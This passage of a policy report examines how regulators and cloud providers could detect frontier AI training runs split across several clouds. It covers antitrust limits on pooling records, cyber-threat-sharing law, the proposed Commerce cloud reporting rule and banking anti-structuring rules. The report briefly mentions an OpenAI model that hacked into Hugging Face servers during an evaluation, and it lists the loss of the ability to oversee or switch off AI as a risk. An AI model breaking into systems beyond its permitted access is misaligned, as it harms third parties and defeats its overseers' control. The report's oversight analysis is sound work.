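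Clouds can reduce the risk if the pool passes on only facts and each cloud decides how to respond without consulting the others. If they all dropped the developer in the same week, the developer could still argue that they had secretly agreed to do so, although similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. It would be safer for a regulator to investigate and, if the law allowed, order the clouds to stop serving the developer.

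### The gap in US guidance

Cloud providers have little official advice on exchanging data with rivals. General US guidelines on collaboration between competitors had existed since 2000, but the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked the public what should replace them and listed "information and data sharing" among the subjects that might need new guidance (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*). They later moved the deadline for comments from 24 April to 21 May (Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

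The agencies said they would use the comments to consider new guidance but did not commit to issuing any. Both now criticise the 2024 withdrawal for leaving businesses without rules to follow. They say they want to build on the 2000 guidelines, so any replacement may well allow more collaboration than the Agri Stats case suggests.

Until then, cloud providers that want to pool records can ask the Department of Justice for a business review, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. They would need to submit a definite plan that specifies who receives the records and what each provider learns in return. A favourable answer would not stop a customer from suing.

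## Cyber-threat sharing and the Frontier Model Forum

Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what cloud providers may tell each other about their customers. The closest US precedents come from cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies told rival companies they could exchange data about attacks, and in 2015 Congress exempted such exchanges from antitrust law. AI developers now want similar protection for cooperation on safety. Several already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose director says antitrust concerns limit what members can discuss.

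### The 2014 statement

A company that finds a new computer virus can send other companies the virus's signature, a string of data that identifies it, so their software can block it. By 2014, some companies were reluctant to do this because their advisers had warned them about exchanging information with competitors. That April, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission wrote in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

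The agencies based their argument mostly on the kind of information involved. Companies would typically exchange threat signatures, malicious web addresses or the source of an attack that floods a network with traffic. Such data is technical and seems unlikely to help anyone raise prices. The agencies contrasted it with information about prices, costs, output levels and business plans, which could help competitors coordinate.

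One precedent dates from 2000, when the Department of Justice told the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body, that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to share security information. The companies planned to exchange best practices and known vulnerabilities, and perhaps later live data on attacks. They agreed not to discuss equipment prices or recommend vendors.

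Cloud providers could probably share some detection knowledge on the same basis. Without naming a customer, one provider could tell the others which power and memory readings reveal a disguised training job, or what the traffic between two halves of a run looks like. Each provider would then get better at recognising training on its own machines. But to add up the parts of a split run, someone would need records of how much compute each customer rented. Unlike virus signatures, these records reveal information about the provider's business, and they are much closer to the output levels and business plans that worried the agencies.

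The statement also gave companies limited protection. It set out how two federal agencies intended to enforce the law, but a state or private company could still sue. It also drew on the general guidelines for competitors that the agencies withdrew in 2024.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company acting for a "cybersecurity purpose" share a "cyber threat indicator" (information needed to describe or identify a threat) or a "defensive measure" (such as a technique for blocking one) with other companies or the federal government. An exchange that meets these conditions "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

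Before sharing an indicator, the company has to remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. Staff can review the data or filter it with software. This duty covers only details that the company knows are about a specific individual, so it can leave in the name of another company. Everyone who handles the data must also protect it against unauthorised access.

Sharing is voluntary, and companies can share indicators directly or through a federal system that sends them automatically between participants' machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), most of the indicators in that system come from government agencies. The Service also notes that recent inspectors' reviews found no case of anyone sharing personal information in breach of the Act.

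### Two lapses and a series of short renewals

Congress wrote the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, and it did, at the start of that autumn's government shutdown. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, through spending bills. By November 2026 it had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The spending act for fiscal year 2026 extended the cyber threat-sharing law to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then kept the law in force by moving the deadline to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the law's protections through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through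 defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties, and a House committee approved one unanimously in 2025. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has been the obstacle. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he says he will support a renewal only with an amendment, largely unrelated to antitrust, that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

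The uncertainty has done less damage than one might expect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though he thought its absence might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that companies with established habits and contacts can manage with weak legal protection, though it may deter new efforts.

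A pool of compute records would be new, and even if the Act covered it, cloud providers could hardly plan around protection that Congress renews for months at a time. A 90-day training run that began on 1 October 2026 would still have almost three weeks to go on 11 December. The Act continues to protect information that companies shared before a lapse, but not what they share during one.

### Whether a compute record is a "cyber threat indicator"

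Suppose Amazon wanted to tell Microsoft that a customer had rented 11,500 H100s for 90 days and appeared to be training a model on them. To use the exemption, Amazon would have to show that this record was a cyber threat indicator. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) lists what can count, such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The list ends with a catch-all, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat", so whether the record qualifies depends mostly on how "cybersecurity threat" is defined.

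| Test | Words of the statute | Virus signature | Record of a customer's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threat? | "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact the security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity" of a system or its data | Yes | Normally no |
| Is the purpose right? | "protecting an information system" or its data | Yes | Normally no |
| Does an exclusion apply? | "customer lists, or information regarding future competitive planning" | No | Probably yes |

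Hiding a large run usually fails the first test because the developer does nothing to the cloud's machines that the cloud hasn't agreed to. It rents the chips and uses them for computing. It may be breaking California's reporting law, but it is not attacking a computer, so a cloud that looks for such a run is helping to enforce a reporting duty, which is not the purpose the Act requires.

A lawyer could argue for a broader reading of the Act, which covers any action on a computer system that "may result in" an unauthorised effort to harm one. A powerful model might later break into other companies' systems, so training it could count as such an action. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* mentions that an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation. But a court would probably hesitate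 to accept this reading, because it would make training almost any capable model a cybersecurity threat, even if the developer had properly declared the run.

The Act would more easily cover a developer that trained on chips reached through a stolen account, or started from parameters stolen from a rival, because the unauthorised access would be a threat in the ordinary sense. The clouds could then share what they needed to identify it. A false name on a contract is a harder case. The Act doesn't treat conduct as a threat if it only breaches a consumer's terms of service. A frontier developer is not a consumer, but the cloud would still have to explain what harm the false name did to its systems.

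Even a record that passed the first two tests would run into the exclusion. According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, nothing in the Act permits boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or competitive plans. A pool of records covering every customer above a certain size would be a customer list, even if a single customer's record arguably is not. The start and end dates of large training runs also come close to competitive planning.

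The exclusion exists to stop companies from using security as a pretext for collusion. It barely hinders cybersecurity, because companies can block a virus without sharing customer lists. But it would stop providers from sharing the customer information in compute records, which is the main thing they need to exchange.

The Act also does not override contracts, so a cloud provider that promised to keep a customer's records confidential would still have to do so. A state that received an indicator under the Act generally could not use it to regulate a company's lawful activity. California could argue that an undeclared run is unlawful, but it would have to establish that before using the indicator this way.

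### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, its members, cooperate on AI safety. They fund outside safety research and, in March 2025, announced an agreement to share information with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found "very few public details" about how the sharing works.

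In 2026, the members' main concern was adversarial distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that Chinese developers had done this on a large scale, using deception to get access to their models. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that such copying had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

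Detecting distillation is in some ways like detecting a split run. A developer can collect outputs from several companies' models, and Meserole testified, according to Just Security, that the evidence needed to counter it is spread across many companies. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies compare account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. (Hashing turns a text into a fixed code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.)

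According to Meserole, the members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and they had not discussed how to counter it. If that is right, doubts about antitrust law have stopped companies from cooperating against people who are taking something from all of them. Compute records would be harder to share, because the customer may be one of a cloud provider's largest, and rival providers would like its business.

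The evidence that antitrust law is the real obstacle to cooperation comes largely from people who want the law changed. Just Security's article reports that employees of leading developers often say in private that company lawyers are a central reason for the lack of cooperation, but a company that doesn't want to help a competitor could cite legal advice as an excuse. The article discloses that its authors drafted their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. They also accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may play a part.

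OpenAI and Anthropic also cooperated directly in 2025 by testing each other's models, but only models they had already released. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit, but the companies could equally have wanted to keep unreleased models from a rival.

The Forum would be an awkward place to pool compute records. Its members include the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Meta, which runs many chips mainly for its own use. But Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply OpenAI, are not members, and neither is SpaceX's AI business, although SpaceX supplies Anthropic. If a developer split a run equally between Amazon and Oracle, the Forum's members would have records of only half of it. As members, OpenAI and Anthropic would also help run a body that checks on customers like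 themselves.

### Four ways to give companies more certainty

The quickest remedy is new guidance from the two agencies. It could include a safe harbour, like their former safety zone for health-care surveys. Felstead wants them to restore the withdrawn guidelines and add one for AI safety research. The agencies may be receptive, since Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against withdrawing the guidelines. Several think tanks made similar requests in the agencies' 2026 consultation. Guidance is also easier to correct than a statute. However, as in 2014, it would not protect a cloud provider from lawsuits by customers or states.

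Companies can also ask about a specific plan in advance through a business review letter from the Department of Justice or an advisory opinion from the Federal Trade Commission. This has worked for other information exchanges. In 2013, the Commission's staff told a group of money transmitters that their exchange was unlikely to harm competition. After the cybersecurity statement, the Department of Justice issued its first letter within six months, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014).

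According to Just Security, these procedures are too slow for AI security because they often take months, while a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to warn a competitor the same day. The delay matters less for pooling compute records, since cloud providers would need a long time to build the pool anyway. They could also describe it precisely enough for the agencies to assess, so advance review is the most suitable existing route for sharing these records.

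A third possibility is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, so he proposes amending it to cover pauses in development that respond to a specific danger.

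Cloud providers might use this law for a joint project to develop and test detection methods. A permanent exchange of customer records would be harder to fit under it, because that is monitoring rather than research. Even if the law applied, it would only reduce the damages the providers might have to pay, not make the exchange legal.

The most ambitious remedy is a new statute modelled on the 2015 Act. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays in order to deal with any of six risks:

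- theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including by distillation
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- weak security that exposes AI to one of these dangers or to access directed by one of the four countries

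The bill covers risks that arise during training, so it comes closer to covering compute records than the 2015 Act does. But its list of risks does not include a large undeclared training run. Cloud providers would have to argue that an unknown frontier model reduces people's ability to oversee AI, and a court might answer that the records show only how large the run was. A statute meant to protect the pooling of compute records would have to mention those records explicitly.

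### Safety as a cover for collusion

To prevent abuse, the bill would require a company relying on the protection to prove that it acted in good faith and only to deal with a listed risk. The company would also need internal controls on other uses of what it learned. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice before coordinating a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risk worse.

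These safeguards have not persuaded the critics. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for permission to coordinate with rivals to slow AI development. A week later, Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration has since called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics fear that large developers will use safety rules to keep smaller ones out.

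Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance or quick business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the people it quoted, but their reasons don't depend on who they are.

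Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No such exemption appears to have become law.

Much of this argument is about agreements to slow down, which directly reduce what customers can buy. A pool of compute records would not, so it should be easier to defend. But it would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft an ongoing reason to discuss how many chips each customer was renting, and they could use the same meetings to discuss capacity or agree to drop a customer. The Department of Justice had a similar worry in 1998, when companies were exchanging fixes for the Year 2000 computer bug. It approved the exchanges but warned against using them to share prices or agree to avoid certain suppliers.

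The energy companies dealt with this problem by keeping sensitive subjects out of their discussions. Cloud providers can leave out prices but not customers, so they would have to control who received the records, for example by sending them only to the government. Congress already requires this kind of one-way reporting in cybersecurity, under a 2022 law that makes certain companies tell the government when they suffer a cyber incident or pay a ransom. A cloud provider that reported large training jobs in the same way would have little need for an antitrust exemption.

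## The US proposal to have cloud providers report training runs

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a one-way reporting rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a large model. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The Bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule. The companies' reports would have contained almost everything a public body needs to piece together a split run, but the parts of such a run would rarely have triggered a report.

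### Customer checks and training reports

The Bureau was carrying out two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for know-your-customer checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training.

Both duties would have applied to US companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software, including "bare metal" servers. US resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries did not. The Bureau expected the rule to affect about 25 direct providers, and as many as 1,837 companies if every US telecoms reseller also resold cloud services.

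A provider would have had to collect every new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses, but verify only the foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, defined as anyone who exercised "substantial control" over it or owned at least 25%. Providers could have chosen their own methods as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The Bureau estimated that this would take about 20 minutes, or $39, per new account.

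The training report would have been due within 15 days of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The provider would have had to report only if it had "knowledge" of the transaction, which included having reason to believe it had occurred or deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the Bureau's examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. The company must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model. In another, a job is too small to report at first but becomes reportable when the plans change. Foreign resellers would have reported to their US provider, which would have had to pass the report on.

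The Bureau left the size of a "large" model to later rules. Until those appeared, a model met the provisional test in Executive Order 14110 if its training used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit speed used earlier, so a run on 38,000 H100s would not have met the test even if one provider hosted all of it.

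Providers with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the customer checks, though not from the training reports. Joining a consortium for detecting malicious activity through privacy-preserving data sharing would count in a provider's favour. A provider that broke the rules risked a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

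### Adding up the reports in one place

The proposed training report had most of the fields that a detector needs:

| Field | Use in finding a split run |
|---|---|
| Customer's names and ultimate beneficial owner | Match a subsidiary at one provider with its parent at another |
| Payment details and IP addresses | Connect accounts under different names |
| Estimated number of operations | Can be added up across providers |
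| Expected start and completion dates | Reveal matching parts while the run is still under way |
| Type of chip | Helps to check the estimate of operations |

If a foreign developer split the earlier example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP among four US providers and all four reported their parts, the Bureau would receive four reports of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with the same owner and overlapping dates. It could add them up without any provider learning what the others had reported.

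Neither competition law nor customer contracts should prevent a provider from reporting training runs, because each provider is obeying a legal duty and has made no agreement with its rivals. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already rely on private companies in this way. Airlines, for example, have to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

The reports would also partly provide the shared customer identifier that Seferis and Fist assume in their algorithm. But matching customers across providers would be only as reliable as the checks on their identity. In a company with five equal owners, nobody owns more than 25%, so each provider would have to judge who had "substantial control", and two providers might reach different answers. A provider exempt from the customer checks would still have to name the owner and certify that the report was correct,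 but it would have no specific duty to verify the name first.

The proposed reports would not have included network traffic. If a developer had split a run across four providers, the Bureau could not have told from the four reports alone whether they described one large model or four smaller ones. It could have asked each provider for more information, and the provider would have had another 15 days to respond.

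### How low the trigger has to be

In principle, the reporting duty covered split runs, because it depended on the model that a transaction "could result" in. A provider that knew its customer was training the rest of a large model elsewhere would have had to report its own part. But providers usually don't know what their customers train elsewhere, so with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, all four providers in the example could comply without reporting anything. The Bureau would then have no reports to combine.

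A regulator can close this gap by setting the reporting trigger well below the legal threshold, as Seferis and Fist do with their limit of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the effect on the example run, assuming 34% utilisation and an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Reporting trigger (FLOP) | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Cost of that computing | Providers needed to keep every part of the run unreported |
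|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,000 | $250 million | 2 |
| 10^25 | 3,800 | $25 million | 13 |
| 10^24 | 380 | $2.5 million | 121 |

With only about 25 direct providers in the United States, a trigger of 10^25 might look low enough. It would be if the regulator only needed one report, because a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can't be divided among fewer than 13 providers without at least one part reaching the trigger. But the regulator also needs the total, and some parts may be too small to report. If n providers host a run and at least one reports, the unreported parts add up to less than

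(n − 1) × trigger

With ten providers and a reporting trigger of 10^25 FLOP, the regulator could miss up to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 90% of the Californian threshold. Lowering the trigger to 10^24 FLOP would reduce this to at most 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 9% of the threshold. The regulator could then allow for the unreported compute by questioning any customer whose reported total exceeded 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

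Each trigger also needs a period over which the provider adds up a customer's jobs, because otherwise the customer could stay below the trigger with a series of short contracts. A longer period catches slower runs but also many more ordinary customers. Over 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a run, 63 H100s (eight servers) would reach 10^24 FLOP.

Nobody seems to have estimated how many reports this would produce, but the stock of chips sets an upper limit. For every million H100s on the market, at most 26 customers could each reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and about 2,600 could each reach 10^24. The real number would be lower because a few customers rent a large share of the chips. Most of the reports would still concern smaller models or companies using finished models to answer users' questions.

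If one report took as long as the Bureau's low estimate for a provider's annual certification (eight hours for a manager and five for a lawyer), it would cost about $1,700, less than 0.1% of what the customer had spent on computing. The time the regulator would need and the amount of commercial information it would hold are bigger concerns. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers with workloads worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but a trigger of 10^24 operations would extend reporting to customers who spend $2.5 million.

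Two levels of reporting would reduce these costs. At the lower level, providers could send only the customer's identity, chip-hours and dates, which are all in their billing records. They would send the fuller report, with details such as security practices, only when the regulator found that a customer's combined total was close to the legal threshold. Basing the lower level on chip-hours would also avoid arguments about "knowledge", because a provider can count bare-metal servers without knowing what runs on them.

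### Customers and machines outside the proposal

Even with a lower trigger, the proposal would have missed most of the runs that matter under California's and New York's laws, because it covered only foreign customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers also record and check domestic customers who use compute at frontier scale. That would probably need a different legal basis, since the Bureau relied on emergency powers against foreign threats.

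The Bureau would see only part of a run that included a provider abroad. If a foreign developer did half of the example run on American clouds and half on a European one, the Bureau could count at most 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries, so if an American cloud company signed its European customers through an Irish subsidiary, their runs might go unreported unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's services.

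Several people who commented on the plan worried that customers would leave. When the Bureau first asked for views, in 2021, some companies warned that the threat of being cut off would send foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. The plan did not yet include training reports, but the same concern came up once it did. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, called the customer checks an important step but advised the Bureau to delay monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Heim and colleagues also think that oversight depends on adoption by several countries. However, a US-only rule would still cover any part of a run on American clouds, and waiting for allies would delay that coverage.

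Other objections were about whether the checks would work. Some of the 21 comments in 2021 argued that skilled attackers would get past identity verification, and most expressed concern about the cost. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that flaws in the measures would make them ineffective. The identity objection is stronger for a hacker who needs a few servers for a week than for a developer who needs thousands of chips for months, because a provider has time to investigate such a large customer.

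Companies that train on their own machines were outside the proposal too. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, there is no customer and so no transaction to report. A developer could also own some of its machines and rent the rest. If it did 60% of the example run in its own data centre, cloud reports would show at most 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use, so that a company can't avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. The regulator would then rely on the developer's own figures, with no outside provider to check them.

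Central reporting also gives a government agency commercially sensitive data. The Bureau would have known when each foreign developer planned to start and finish a large run, which chips it used and whether anyone had stolen its models in the previous four years. A leak would give competitors the information that separate reporting is supposed to keep from them. Foreign customers have another reason for concern, because the Bureau also decides which chips their countries may buy. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell to foreign public bodies. A regulator could limit who sees the records and how long it keeps them, or use the cryptographic methods described later to see less of the data.

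### What has replaced the proposal

Executive Order 14110, which had directed the government to require the training reports, was revoked in January 2025. The customer checks rest on a separate order that President Trump issued in 2021, so the Bureau could revive them without the training reports. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on the federal rule-tracking site FR Tracker, lists no final version of either part.

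The Bureau has since approached cloud computing mainly through export controls, which restrict who may use American chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also restricted the export of some trained models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers at risk of assisting a violation were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export its model. In May 2025, the Bureau said it would not enforce the rule. In separate guidance that month, it warned companies that they might need a licence if they knew chips would help train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The guidance gave providers a reason to ask what their customers were training but did not create a register of training runs.

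A much broader measure took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau had until then held that export rules did not cover cloud computing power, a position it took in 2009 and repeated in 2014.

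Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new test. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

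- One H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units
- Chips at the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- Their work in 90 days at 34% utilisation: about 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The Bureau has therefore accepted a limit close to the low trigger that Seferis and Fist suggest, but for a much narrower group of customers. It also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. That definition fits one company with several sites, but it less clearly covers two unrelated clouds that each host half of a run, especially if the halves rarely synchronise. To find such a run, the Bureau would have to add up what one customer rents from different operators. The new limit instead applies to the total capacity that a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides to all the customers covered.

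The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), US-headquartered companies are exempt if the government receives monthly reports. Those reports could help the government locate large clusters, but they cover chip shipments, not the jobs run on the chips.

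Congress has considered two related bills. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly apply export-control law to remote use of controlled chips, but it does not appear to have become law. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This could protect a provider that already suspects misuse, but a provider hosting a quarter of a run may have no suspicion to report. Bills that have not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

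The laws with compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York put their main duties on developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have also required operators of large clusters to identify customers, including American ones, who rented enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A federal register of compute could help enforce these laws only if the Commerce Department were allowed to share its totals with the states and the Commission. Providers and their customers would want strict limits on that sharing, so before the first reports came in, lawmakers would have to decide who may use the records.

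## How banks pool records to find split transactions

Lawmakers who want to detect split training runs could borrow methods from banking, where customers have been splitting transactions for decades. Egan and Heim modelled their know-your-customer scheme for compute on the one banks use. Several countries also let banks share information about their customers, but cloud providers have no clear legal way to do this.

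### From reporting cash to outlawing the split

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce this rule between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed far more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

The obvious way to avoid a report was to split the cash. A bank has to add up the cash it knows one person has deposited in a day across all its branches, so five deposits of $9,000 at one bank still lead to a report. Making each deposit at a different bank avoids the report, because no bank has to count cash deposited at another.

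Congress made the splitting itself a crime in 1986. (Egan and Heim credit the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that Act only extended the offence.) The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements", even if the money didn't come from crime.

The Supreme Court considered a split across several banks in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different local banks. The Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant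 to avoid the report. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the defendant also broke another law or was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Splitting deposits, known as structuring, is an offence only if the purpose is to evade reporting rules, so enforcement can target innocent people. For example, a shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because the shop's insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that most of the structuring seizures it sampled involved legally earned money. Congress restricted such seizures two years later.

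If a customer splits cash across banks, the banks no longer have to report it, but a developer who splits a training run must still obey the laws with compute thresholds. If lawmakers required cloud providers to report large jobs, they might also want to outlaw splitting, but prosecutors would then have to prove that the developer used several clouds to avoid a report.

### Section 314(b): one bank asks another

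Making structuring illegal doesn't help a bank notice it. Section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act lets banks and other financial institutions tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and institutions must first register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The law protects them from civil liability for what they share, including liability under a contract, which the 2015 cybersecurity law doesn't protect against.

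Banks share records by contacting each other directly, without a central database. They can do this verbally, in writing, through an electronic platform or in real time (Willkie, 2026). They can exchange personal details, and guidance that the U.S. Treasury announced in June 2026 also lists surveillance video and cyber-related data. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*, the receiving bank doesn't have to serve the customer already, because it may need the information to decide whether to open an account. Both banks must keep the information secure and use it only for the purposes the law allows. They can't share the suspicious activity reports they send to the government, or reveal that a report exists.

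The 2026 guidance also confirmed that banks may share information about suspected fraud. Sidley's *Beyond AML* describes this as encouragement to use section 314(b) as a front-line tool against fraud. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that many banks had been wary because they weren't sure the law protected them. They may still have reason to be wary, since the guidance is only FinCEN's reading of the statute and no court has tested it. If banks still hesitate 25 years after Congress gave them immunity, cloud providers will probably want a statute that protects them more clearly. There appear to be no public figures for how many schemes this sharing has uncovered.

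Asking one bank at a time works only if someone is already suspicious and knows which bank to ask. A bank often knows, because a payment identifies the bank at the other end. A cloud provider hosting a quarter of a training run has no such record of where the rest is. It would have to ask every competitor, revealing its customer's identity to each of them.

### COSMIC: sharing after red flags

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) built a central platform called COSMIC with six large commercial banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. It has been running since 1 April 2024. MAS (2024) says it is aimed at criminals who exploit the "information silos" between banks by opening accounts at several of them.

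The Financial Services and Markets Act allows banks to share customer information through COSMIC only to detect or prevent financial crime, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. MAS (2024) adds that banks must have safeguards to keep the information confidential. For now, sharing is voluntary and covers three risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

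A bank can't look up just anyone. It may share information about a customer only if that customer shows several warning signs, or "red flags", and meets a set threshold. Allen & Gledhill (2021) described three kinds of message in the original proposal:

1. **Request:** a bank explains its concern about a customer and asks another bank for information.
2. **Provide:** a bank volunteers its concerns to others with a link to the customer's activities. A bank that receives this message must reassess its own customer within a reasonable time.
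3. **Alert:** a bank that has reported a customer to the authorities and decided to drop it warns the other participants through a watchlist.

MAS can see the information, and so can Singapore's financial intelligence unit, the police office that receives suspicious transaction reports.

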